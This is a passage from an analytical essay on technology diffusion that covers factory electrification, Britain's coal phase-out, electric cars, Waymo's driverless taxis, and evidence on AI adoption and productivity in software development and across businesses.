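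Owners had little reason to scrap a factory that still worked. A multi-storey building designed around a steam engine might have decades of use left, and adding a few electric motors brought only part of the gain. The full benefits mostly came only after firms built new factories, which they did in large numbers during the 1920s.

Toolmakers also had to change their machines, which had pulleys for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to unit drive. That year, the engineer F. B. Duncan argued for completely redesigning machine tools around the motor. A textbook published in 1928 still described the built-in motor as a trend.

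Cheap power from outside the factory came late too. In 1909, 64% of motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity bought from utilities, which had built large steam turbines and joined local networks. Some utilities offered expertise along with power. Detroit Edison, for example, announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and provide the engineering work free.

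David and Wright add another cause, a change in the labour market that had little to do with electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers more reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. They increasingly wanted people who could read, calculate and keep learning new routines, and American high schools were producing many more of them.

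British factories had a similar turning point. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. British manufacturing started electrifying later than American manufacturing but moved faster, and was about as electrified by the end of the 1930s. Its total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before 1914, but this was still far short of the American surge. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to education and training, since Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing had properly replaced them.

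### How well David's account has held up

Later researchers, who had more detailed data than David did, disagree with parts of this account. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) dispute the delay itself in *Powering Up Productivity*. They compared counties within 70 kilometres of early hydroelectric plants, where electricity was cheap, with counties farther away. In each group, they measured the productivity gap between power-intensive industries, to which electricity mattered most, and other industries. Power-intensive industries near the plants were already pulling ahead by 1900. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, they were also using more capital and had a different mix of jobs.

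When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, the long delay reappeared. They conclude that electricity raised productivity quickly wherever it was cheap, and that the gain was slow only at the national level. On this account, many factories were waiting for affordable power rather than slowly learning how to use it. This seriously challenges the usual version of David's story, although David and Wright also treated cheap utility power as one condition for the surge. The finding doesn't explain why output per hour grew so much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, when electricity's share rose by even more.

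Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Damron compared each mill before and after the switch and estimated that electricity raised total factor productivity by 9%. The advantage over unelectrified mills was much larger for fully electric mills than for those that still used some steam or water power. This fits David's view that old equipment held back the gain.

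Damron also found that mills with water wheels switched to electricity more slowly than mills with steam engines, probably because their owners had already invested heavily in water power. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to be electric, as were factories owned by corporations, which could raise money more easily. When mills electrified, their highest wages rose by about 4.5% for men and 3.5% for women, while their lowest wages did not change.

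A gain of 9% is too small to explain the productivity surge of the 1920s on its own. Electricity's share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in that decade. If each newly electrified factory had gained 9%, productivity across manufacturing would have risen by about 2%, whereas the estimates that David and Wright use show total factor productivity rising by 76%. David's account therefore depends on large gains in new factories and in factories that already had motors and switched to unit drive. Damron's method would miss most of those gains, so the result doesn't refute David's account, but it leaves much of the surge to be explained by other causes.

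*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) reaches a similar view from national data. It estimates that electricity contributed 0.23 percentage points of the 1.63% yearly growth in total factor productivity across the private economy in the 1920s, or about 14%. This includes indirect gains in manufacturing from the spread of motors, which were smaller than David had suggested. Damron's survey of the literature gives a higher share for manufacturing alone, between a quarter and a half. On either measure, most of the growth had other sources, among which Bakker and colleagues emphasise education, industrial research and the readiness of American firms to discard old machinery.

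David's central claim holds in a weaker form. The biggest gains came from reorganising production, but part of the delay was due to a shortage of cheap power, and electricity was one of several causes of the 1920s productivity surge. David and Wright warned against using the history of the electric motor to predict when computers would raise productivity. They thought the comparison showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but could not show that a surge was coming. The same caution applies to citing electricity to explain away today's modest productivity gains from AI.

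### How Britain stopped burning coal for power

Britain's last coal-fired power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, shut down on 30 September 2024, according to Electric Insights' *The UK leads the world in phasing out coal power* (2024). The world's first had opened on London's Holborn Viaduct in 1882. Lempriere, Evans and colleagues calculate in *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* (2024) that British coal plants burned 4.6 billion tonnes of coal and emitted 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over those 142 years.

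Falling demand for electricity mattered about as much as wind in ending coal power in Britain. Frost's *How the UK phased out coal in 12 years* (2024) credits "nudging power plants to close and boosting renewables" in its headline, and both were also large causes. The next table gives approximate changes in yearly electricity supply between 2012 and 2023, based on the British government's energy statistics. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and Britain used about 320 of them in 2023.

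| Part of the electricity supply | Change from 2012 to 2023, in terawatt-hours a year |
|---|---|
| Coal power | −140 |
| Wind power | +60 |
| Solar power and bioenergy (mostly wood and waste) | +30 |
| Net imports | +10 |
| Nuclear power | −30 |
| Gas power | little change |
| Total supply needed | −60 |

Demand fell because lights and appliances became more efficient and heavy industry shrank. Gas also helped replace coal, but the table doesn't show this because it compares only the first year with the last. In 2016 alone, coal power fell from about 76 to 31 terawatt-hours while gas power rose from about 100 to 143. Wind and solar later replaced much of that added gas power.

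Gas power could expand so quickly because the plants already existed. Companies had built many of them in the 1990s, and in 2012, when gas was expensive and coal was cheap, they ran far below capacity. A change in relative costs was enough to shift production from coal plants to these gas plants.

The government caused much of that change with a carbon tax on fuel for power stations, which began in April 2013 and reached £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2015. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and an efficient gas plant about 0.4. The tax therefore added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and £7 to the cost of gas power, a difference of £9 when electricity sold for around £40. Grant Wilson and Iain Staffell, in *Rapid fuel switching from coal to natural gas through effective carbon pricing* (2018), stress that such a price works quickly only where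 spare gas plants and fuel supplies already exist. In *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonization* (2022), Marion Leroutier compared Britain with a weighted mix of other European countries and estimated that the tax lowered the power sector's emissions by about a fifth to a quarter between 2013 and 2017. Gas also became cheaper in those years, so the tax was not the only cause of the switch.

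European air pollution rules had already forced some of the oldest plants to close. A plant whose owner chose not to fit equipment to clean its exhaust gases could run for only 20,000 more hours from 2008 and had to close by the end of 2015. Kingsnorth, Cockenzie and Didcot A, all large coal stations, closed between December 2012 and March 2013.

The promise to end coal power came later. The Hindu's *Britain to become first G7 country to end coal power* (2024) reports that coal supplied almost 30% of Britain's electricity when the government announced the policy in 2015, and just over 1% in 2023. The first figure fits 2014 better, since coal's share for all of 2015 was nearer 22%. Coal's share was already falling fast when ministers set a closing date, but the date gave owners a good reason not to spend money on keeping old plants open.

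These causes depended on each other, so their contributions can't be added up to 100%. Without the carbon tax, the new wind farms might have displaced gas instead of coal. The tax would mostly have raised electricity bills if there had been no gas plants, at least until companies could build something else.

### How fast can an energy transition go?

How long Britain's coal exit took depends on the starting date. Coal supplied 39% of British electricity in 2012, an unusually high share, up from about 30% the year before. If the substitution curve for everything other than coal starts in 2012, its slope is about 0.35 a year, which means 12 years to go from 10% to 90%. Starting in 2011 gives 15 years. Coal had supplied roughly two-thirds of British electricity in 1990, so the whole decline took more than three decades, with a fast period at the end.

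Scholars have also argued over how long larger energy transitions take. The energy historian Vaclav Smil holds that they take decades because they require new mines, pipelines, power stations and machines. Coal, for example, rose from about 5% of the world's energy around 1840 to half around 1900. Benjamin Sovacool replied in *How Long Will It Take?* (2016) that some transitions have been much faster. Indonesia moved millions of households from kerosene to gas stoves in about three years. France made nuclear power a major source of electricity in 11 years, and the Canadian province of Ontario took just as long to end coal power.

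Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet replied in *Apples, Oranges, and Consistent Comparisons of the Temporal Dynamics of Energy Transitions* (2016) that Sovacool's examples used different starting points and often left out the long period in which a technology develops before it spreads. They argued that fast transitions happen mostly in small markets, among late adopters who can copy others, or where a ready substitute fits into the existing system. Sovacool and Frank Geels responded that future transitions need not be as slow as past ones, because governments can push a transition deliberately, which rarely happened before.

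Britain's exit from coal partly supports both sides. Government policy clearly sped it up, as Sovacool and Geels would expect. But substitutes were ready, the wind turbines drew on decades of development in Denmark and elsewhere, and Britain produced less than 2% of the world's electricity. British factories also adopted electric power late and quickly, in the 1930s. American factories, which went first 20 years earlier, took much longer.

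The two cases in this section also suggest that a technology can spread quickly at first, when it fits into an existing system, and still take decades to have its full effect. Coal power could vanish quickly because the electricity that reached homes and offices stayed the same, so kettles and computers worked as before. Factory owners could likewise connect a motor to an old line shaft without much trouble, but they got the larger gain only after changing the building, the machines and the jobs. AI should follow the same pattern unless it can do much of the rebuilding itself.

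### Solar power and electric cars

Solar power and electric cars are a current test of these arguments, because both are spreading worldwide. The research group Ember put solar at 6.9% of the world's electricity in 2024, up from about 1% in 2015. That gives a slope of about 0.2 a year, at which solar's share would take roughly 20 years to go from 10% to 90%, though solar is unlikely to take the whole market. This pace is faster than the electrification of American factories and slower than Britain's exit from coal.

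Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 4% of new cars worldwide in 2020 to just over 20% in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. The slope was close to 0.7 a year up to 2022 and below 0.3 afterward, so the early rate was a poor predictor of the later one. In Norway, a small, wealthy market with generous tax breaks, nearly 90% of new cars in 2024 were fully electric.

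Electric cars make up a much larger share of sales than of cars in use, because most people keep a car for many years. At the end of 2024, they were only about 4% of the world's cars. Even if every new car were electric from now on, petrol cars would remain common for more than a decade.

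## Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis on ordinary roads, and passengers order them with an app. Seventeen years after the project began, its taxis cover only about one in every 15,000 miles driven in the United States. This is slow for a replacement that ought to be easy, like connecting an electric motor to a factory's old line shaft, since the cars and streets stay the same and only the driver changes.

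### From a research project to 15 cities

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project |
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone through Austin, the first such trip on public roads |
| December 2018 | Waymo starts charging for rides near Phoenix, with safety drivers on board |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix |
| 2022–2024 | Driverless service starts in San Francisco (2022), Los Angeles (2023) and Austin (2024) |
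| June 2025 | Atlanta |
| November 2025 | Freeway rides open to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 2026 | More cities, including Miami, Houston and Nashville |

The launch years from 2020 to 2024 come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. By November 2026 Waymo served 15 cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

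Driverless taxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software compares the sensor readings with a detailed map, predicts how other road users will move and plans a path. Remote staff can give guidance when the software cannot choose a path. Phoenix suited this technology because of its wide streets, dry weather and permissive state government.

### How much safer are the cars?

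Waymo's own researchers compared 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The researchers based the human figure on police reports, excluding freeways, and weighted it towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised it to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%.

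IIHS ran an independent check, although it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reviewed reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved automated cars from several companies. It kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and calculated crash rates for Waymo alone. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same urban areas, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

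Both studies find a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27 across the whole urban area, or about 1.9 after the same correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 64% lower than 1.9, whereas Waymo reports a 90% reduction. Dense streets are more dangerous, so some weighting toward them is fair, but much of the San Francisco result depends on that weighting.

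About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, which also improves Waymo's figures because fewer people could get hurt.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a car that was not ready for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

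Nobody yet knows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles. One researcher Zipper interviewed points out that this gives Waymo the higher death rate, but two crashes are far too few to judge by. Human drivers would average 1.6 deaths over the same distance, with a nearly 50% chance of two or more. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison needs about two billion miles, which would take another eight years at Waymo's mid-2026 pace of about 4 million miles a week. Koopman would also restart the count after each major software update, because an update can make the cars safer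 or more dangerous.

### The freeway ban and the recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone on US 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another Waymo car had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that its cars hit nothing there.

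Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The pause affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City-street service continued.

Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Recalls of this kind are software repairs, so the cars don't need to return to a factory.

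The incidents exposed different weaknesses:

- **Closed lanes.** Cones and barriers can overrule what the map and lane markings indicate. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June for driving past closed ramps into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* adds that the DMV had imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. The failure came back despite both measures, so the repairs seem to have covered some kinds of closure and missed others. In late November Waymo was still working on a remedy.
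- **Police on the road.** Officers holding back traffic expect drivers to work out what they want. The car on Interstate 280 apparently treated them as slow vehicles to overtake. The second November recall dealt with a related problem, in which cars stopped for an officer's hand signal but did not stay stopped. Waymo had already sent out a fix for this, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.
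- **Many cars failing at once.** When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars froze and blocked major intersections. In April 2026 the taxis of a Chinese company, Apollo Go, stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but a fleet running the same software can make one mistake everywhere.

The DMV in effect treats Waymo's whole fleet as a single driver, whereas early traffic laws disciplined drivers individually. After mistakes by four cars, every Waymo was taken off California's freeways. This is harsh compared with how states treat human drivers, but it makes sense if all the cars have the same fault. The favourable crash statistics could not settle the matter, because both studies compare driving only on surface streets.

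### Is this the start of an S-curve?

Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggested that a million was likely by early 2026. The actual figure in mid-2026 was just over 500,000, according to the technology industry group NetChoice.

Waymo's half a million rides a week are still a small part of the market. Lyft, the smaller of the two big American ride-hailing companies, reported about 830 million rides in the United States and Canada in 2024, or 16 million a week. Waymo's total is about 3% of Lyft's, and probably around 1% of all American ride-hailing. Americans make roughly 4 billion car trips a week, according to the 2022 federal travel survey, so Waymo provides about one in 8,000.

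On the logistic curve, percentage growth barely slows until the newcomer has a sizeable share. Waymo's rides grew at a rate equivalent to *a* = 1.7 per year from 2023 to 2025, and about 0.6 from then until mid-2026. Waymo has only one in 8,000 car trips, so a shortage of trips to replace can't explain the slowdown. Either something is holding back supply, or the market Waymo can win at its present prices is much smaller than all car travel.

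The mileage figures show the same slowdown. The table gives driverless miles in millions, calculated from the totals that Waymo and EVMagz published.

| Area | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 22.2 | 23.5 | +6% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 23.6 | 28.9 | +22% |
| Los Angeles | 21.4 | 29.2 | +37% |
| Austin | 7.5 | 10.3 | +38% |
| All four | 74.8 | 92.0 | +23% |

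Total mileage had grown by about 60% in the previous half-year. Growth was slowest in Phoenix, the oldest market. Demand there may have levelled off, or Waymo may have sent new cars to other cities. The table leaves out some of those cities, so Waymo's total growth was faster than 23%.

Small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal from such a low base. Waymo would reach a tenth of American driving in a little over four years at a growth rate of 1.7 a year, but in about 12 years at 0.6. The record so far fits the early part of an S-curve, but it also fits a service that levels off as a successful kind of taxi.

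### What has held expansion back

Rare situations have been the most persistent obstacle. Most of the project's first 11 years went into making cars that could work without a driver, and Waymo still lost its freeway service in 2026 because of unusual events. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which automated cars fail are routine for people. Average crash rates are a poor measure of how cars handle such cases, since a car can avoid nearly every collision and still misread a row of cones.

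The number of cars is probably the tightest limit on growth in the cities Waymo already serves. Each car covers roughly 1,000 miles a week, so covering a tenth of American driving would take about six million cars. Waymo has not published what a car costs, but the sensors and computers make it far more expensive than an ordinary taxi. Someone also has to charge, clean and repair the fleet. Electric cab companies had similar trouble with fleet costs around 1900.

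Mapping is less of an obstacle to expansion than it used to be. Waymo still surveys each new area and tests there in stages, but it expanded from four metropolitan areas at the end of 2024 to 15 less than two years later. Insurance doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle either. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

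Permit requirements have mostly delayed particular Waymo services rather than stopped the company. California requires one permit from the DMV to run driverless cars and another from its utilities commission to charge passengers. Waymo could not charge for fully driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. The freeway ban is more serious because it has no end date. The DMV will lift it once Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work.

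Riders have accepted driverless taxis well, and Zipper notes that many people in San Francisco pay more for a Waymo than for a ride with a human driver. The public is much less tolerant of crashes. Uber's self-driving programme never recovered after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a woman about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company the next year. The head of GHSA, the association of state road safety officials, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. This double standard is partly reasonable while nobody knows how often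 the software will cause deaths.

### Whether beating human drivers is enough

Self-driving cars have not rapidly replaced human drivers, although there has been evidence for years that they drive more safely. A 2017 IIHS study found that Google's test cars, which had people on board to take over, crashed 64% less often than human drivers. Fully driverless cars have had a good safety record since at least 2023. Rides have grown 50-fold since then, which is fast for any transport business, but the effect on American roads as a whole is still too small to notice.

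One reason is that people pay for more than safety. Most Americans already own a car and have little reason to sell it if a driverless taxi costs more than an Uber. Waymo can win over ride-hailing customers with a safer and more pleasant trip. To replace private cars, its taxis would have to be cheap and always nearby, including in suburbs where a taxi might drive several miles empty to reach each passenger.

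More capable AI could help with some of this, particularly construction zones and police signals. Supporters of the event account can also fairly say that Waymo's software is much narrower than the AI they have in mind. But even perfect driving software would need millions of cars to run on.

Rapid replacement might also save fewer lives than the crash rates suggest. Zipper argues that comfortable driverless rides will lead people to travel more by car, so deaths per person could stay high even if deaths per mile fell. In California, Waymo's cars drive about half their miles without passengers. If that held elsewhere, Waymo's 82% advantage in injury crashes would shrink to about 64% per mile with a passenger, compared with a private car that never runs empty. Car travel would then have to nearly triple before injury crashes returned to their old level. That much extra travel is unlikely,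 so Zipper's objection is weak for injuries, but it could still hold for deaths because nobody yet knows whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes.

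## AI in software development and the wider economy

Programmers took up AI earlier than most other workers, so their work is the best place to see whether a gain in AI capability leads to further changes. They can start using a new AI tool on the day it comes out, whereas a driverless taxi service needs more cars to carry more passengers. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were using AI to write about a third of their new functions (small blocks of code that each do one job), according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

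Programmers save their work in small batches called commits. When a change is ready for review, they open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it into the shared code. The finished software then goes out to users as a release. AI can speed up each of these stages by a different amount.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

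The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. But other things changed at the company in that time, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By this estimate, AI raised output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two other statistical methods put the average effect since adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The researchers think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

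The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes also grew faster than those for routine maintenance. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain.

The company had trouble checking all the new code. It produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but that measure doesn't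 capture problems that build slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

Conditions were favourable, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

### From more code to more software

Pull requests are useful only once they become software that people run. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each stage of development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active exactly a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

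AI coding tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as the programmer types. Interactive agents edit whole files while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own and return a finished pull request. The table shows how much each generation increased developers' output, as a percentage of their output before they adopted it.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
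|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

Excluding autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves, commits in this study rose by about 140% and releases by 30%. The usual summary slightly exaggerates the gap by comparing the 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity that includes those agents. The release figures also cover only developers who had published something in the weeks before they adopted AI, so they exclude anyone whose first release AI made possible. Among the interactive agents, users of Claude Code published 29% more releases, while users of two rival products showed almost no gain. This difference may be because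 Claude Code's early users were better programmers.

Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026. Yet the new apps and extensions did not attract more use in total. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's releases received in their first three months, and found that the totals were flat or falling on Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

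Either the extra apps are poor, or people have no more time and attention for apps than before. The study cannot show which. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, the kind He and colleagues' company makes.

### What the bottleneck formula implies

In the bottleneck formula, *s* is the share of a job that speeds up and *k* is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose that *k* is 2.4, the rise in commits without autonomous agents, and that the overall gain is the 1.3 seen in releases. Then *s* is about 0.4, meaning that AI would have sped up 40% of the work behind a release. Because the other 60% would take as long as before, even instant coding could raise releases by no more than about 65%. If lines of code are the measure instead, *k* is 10.7, *s* falls to about 0.25 and the ceiling is only 34%, which developers have almost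 reached. The true figure probably lies between these, since AI tends to write longer code than people do for the same purpose.

Demirer and colleagues use a more general version, in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. If the stage below produces *A* times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces this many times as much:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

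The researchers chose the numbers to fit the autocomplete results. However large *A* becomes, one stage can pass on a gain of at most 1.59. Five such stages separate lines of code from releases, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete, which roughly tripled the amount of code, already raised them by 10%. If the model is right, then, faster typing could have raised releases almost no further in 2022, and the later agents helped because they also took over work closer to release.

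This ceiling is probably too low, because the formula holds human effort fixed at every stage. A programmer who saves an hour of typing can spend it on testing. Firms can also change which steps need a person, as the company He and colleagues studied did. If every pull request had still needed a human reviewer, and each reviewer's workload had stayed the same, the company could have handled only 1.5 times as many pull requests as before, rather than 3.1 times. It handled more by letting software do much of the checking, but the gain is real only if AI reviewers catch what people would have caught, which neither study measured.

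The two studies also differ on why the gains grow over time, which matters for how suddenly AI could change other kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models drove most of the growth. Among people who began using Claude Code in its first three weeks, output rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, while autocomplete users in 2022, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise. In the study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. The study also tried to isolate the effect of new models, but an invented release date in August 2025 produced as big a jump as the real ones.

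If better models are the main cause, a new release could raise output at thousands of firms within weeks, much as the event account predicts, whereas gains that come mainly from practice would take each worker months. Demirer and colleagues' comparison is only weak evidence for better models as the main cause, because autocomplete takes so little skill that its users had little to learn.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

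Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys businesses on whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the figure jumped to 17.3%. It had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

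Both stretches give a logistic slope of about 0.5 a year. At that rate, AI use would take roughly nine years to go from 10% to 90% of firms, a little faster than electric trams replaced horse trams and more than three times as fast as American factories electrified. Under the event account, we would expect a steeper slope after a leap in capability, and the figures don't show one. But the Bureau changed its question in the month Opus 4.5 came out, so we couldn't see a sudden rise at that moment. The next comparison may be harder still, because since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, under an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

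Firms seem to anticipate their own adoption of AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, between December 2025 and May 2026, 20–23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The October figure was only slightly higher.

Other measures give much higher numbers because they count different things. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. People use AI more than their employers report. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the firms whose spending the payments company Ramp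 tracks paid for an AI service in September 2026. Ramp's data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software.

None of these shares measures how much work people do with AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan gives an earlier estimate that Americans used generative AI in 0.5–3.5% of their working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. The two ranges are consistent if AI makes each of those hours about 25% more productive. Even if AI made them infinitely productive, the bottleneck formula would cap the gain at 3.6% when *s* is 3.5%. At that level of use, the small number of hours limits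 AI's effect far more than any weaknesses in the models do.

Hours are becoming a worse measure, though, because an agent can work while nobody watches it. The Anthropic Economic Index instead sorts samples of conversations with Claude by task. The Decoder reports that coding made up 35% of use on Claude's website and app in February 2026, and that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of use in three months. People were therefore trying AI on a wider range of work. Anthropic (2026) also found a slight rise in conversations where the user works alongside the AI, so people were not handing over more of their work, at least at that point.

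Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that, in the June edition, about half of the roughly 9,700 Claude users surveyed said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. These people had chosen to use Claude, so their answers don't show what workers in general think. They were also describing what AI could do, which may be far more than what they let it do.

### Jobs, productivity and pay

Few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% said it had raised employment, 2.0% said it had lowered it and 95.7% saw no change. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on employment or productivity over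 the previous three years. For the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%, while their own employees expected jobs to increase.

Employment can also shrink without layoffs if firms stop replacing people who leave. People at 58 companies described few layoffs but less hiring in interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). A manager who hires one graduate instead of two may not think of this as AI reducing employment, so the Census question could easily miss it. However, all 58 companies used Claude, and interviews can't show how much hiring would have fallen without AI. The interviewees also said the most valuable uses often came from reorganising jobs around AI, much as factory owners gained most from electric motors after rearranging their machines.

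National output per hour is a poor guide to AI's contribution because it does not separate any gain from AI from the effects of new equipment, better management and shifts between industries. Ordinary fluctuations would hide an effect as small as the one in Narayanan's slides. A surge as large as the one in factories in the 1920s would be hard to miss, but one is unlikely to be under way, since nine in ten executives report no effect on productivity.

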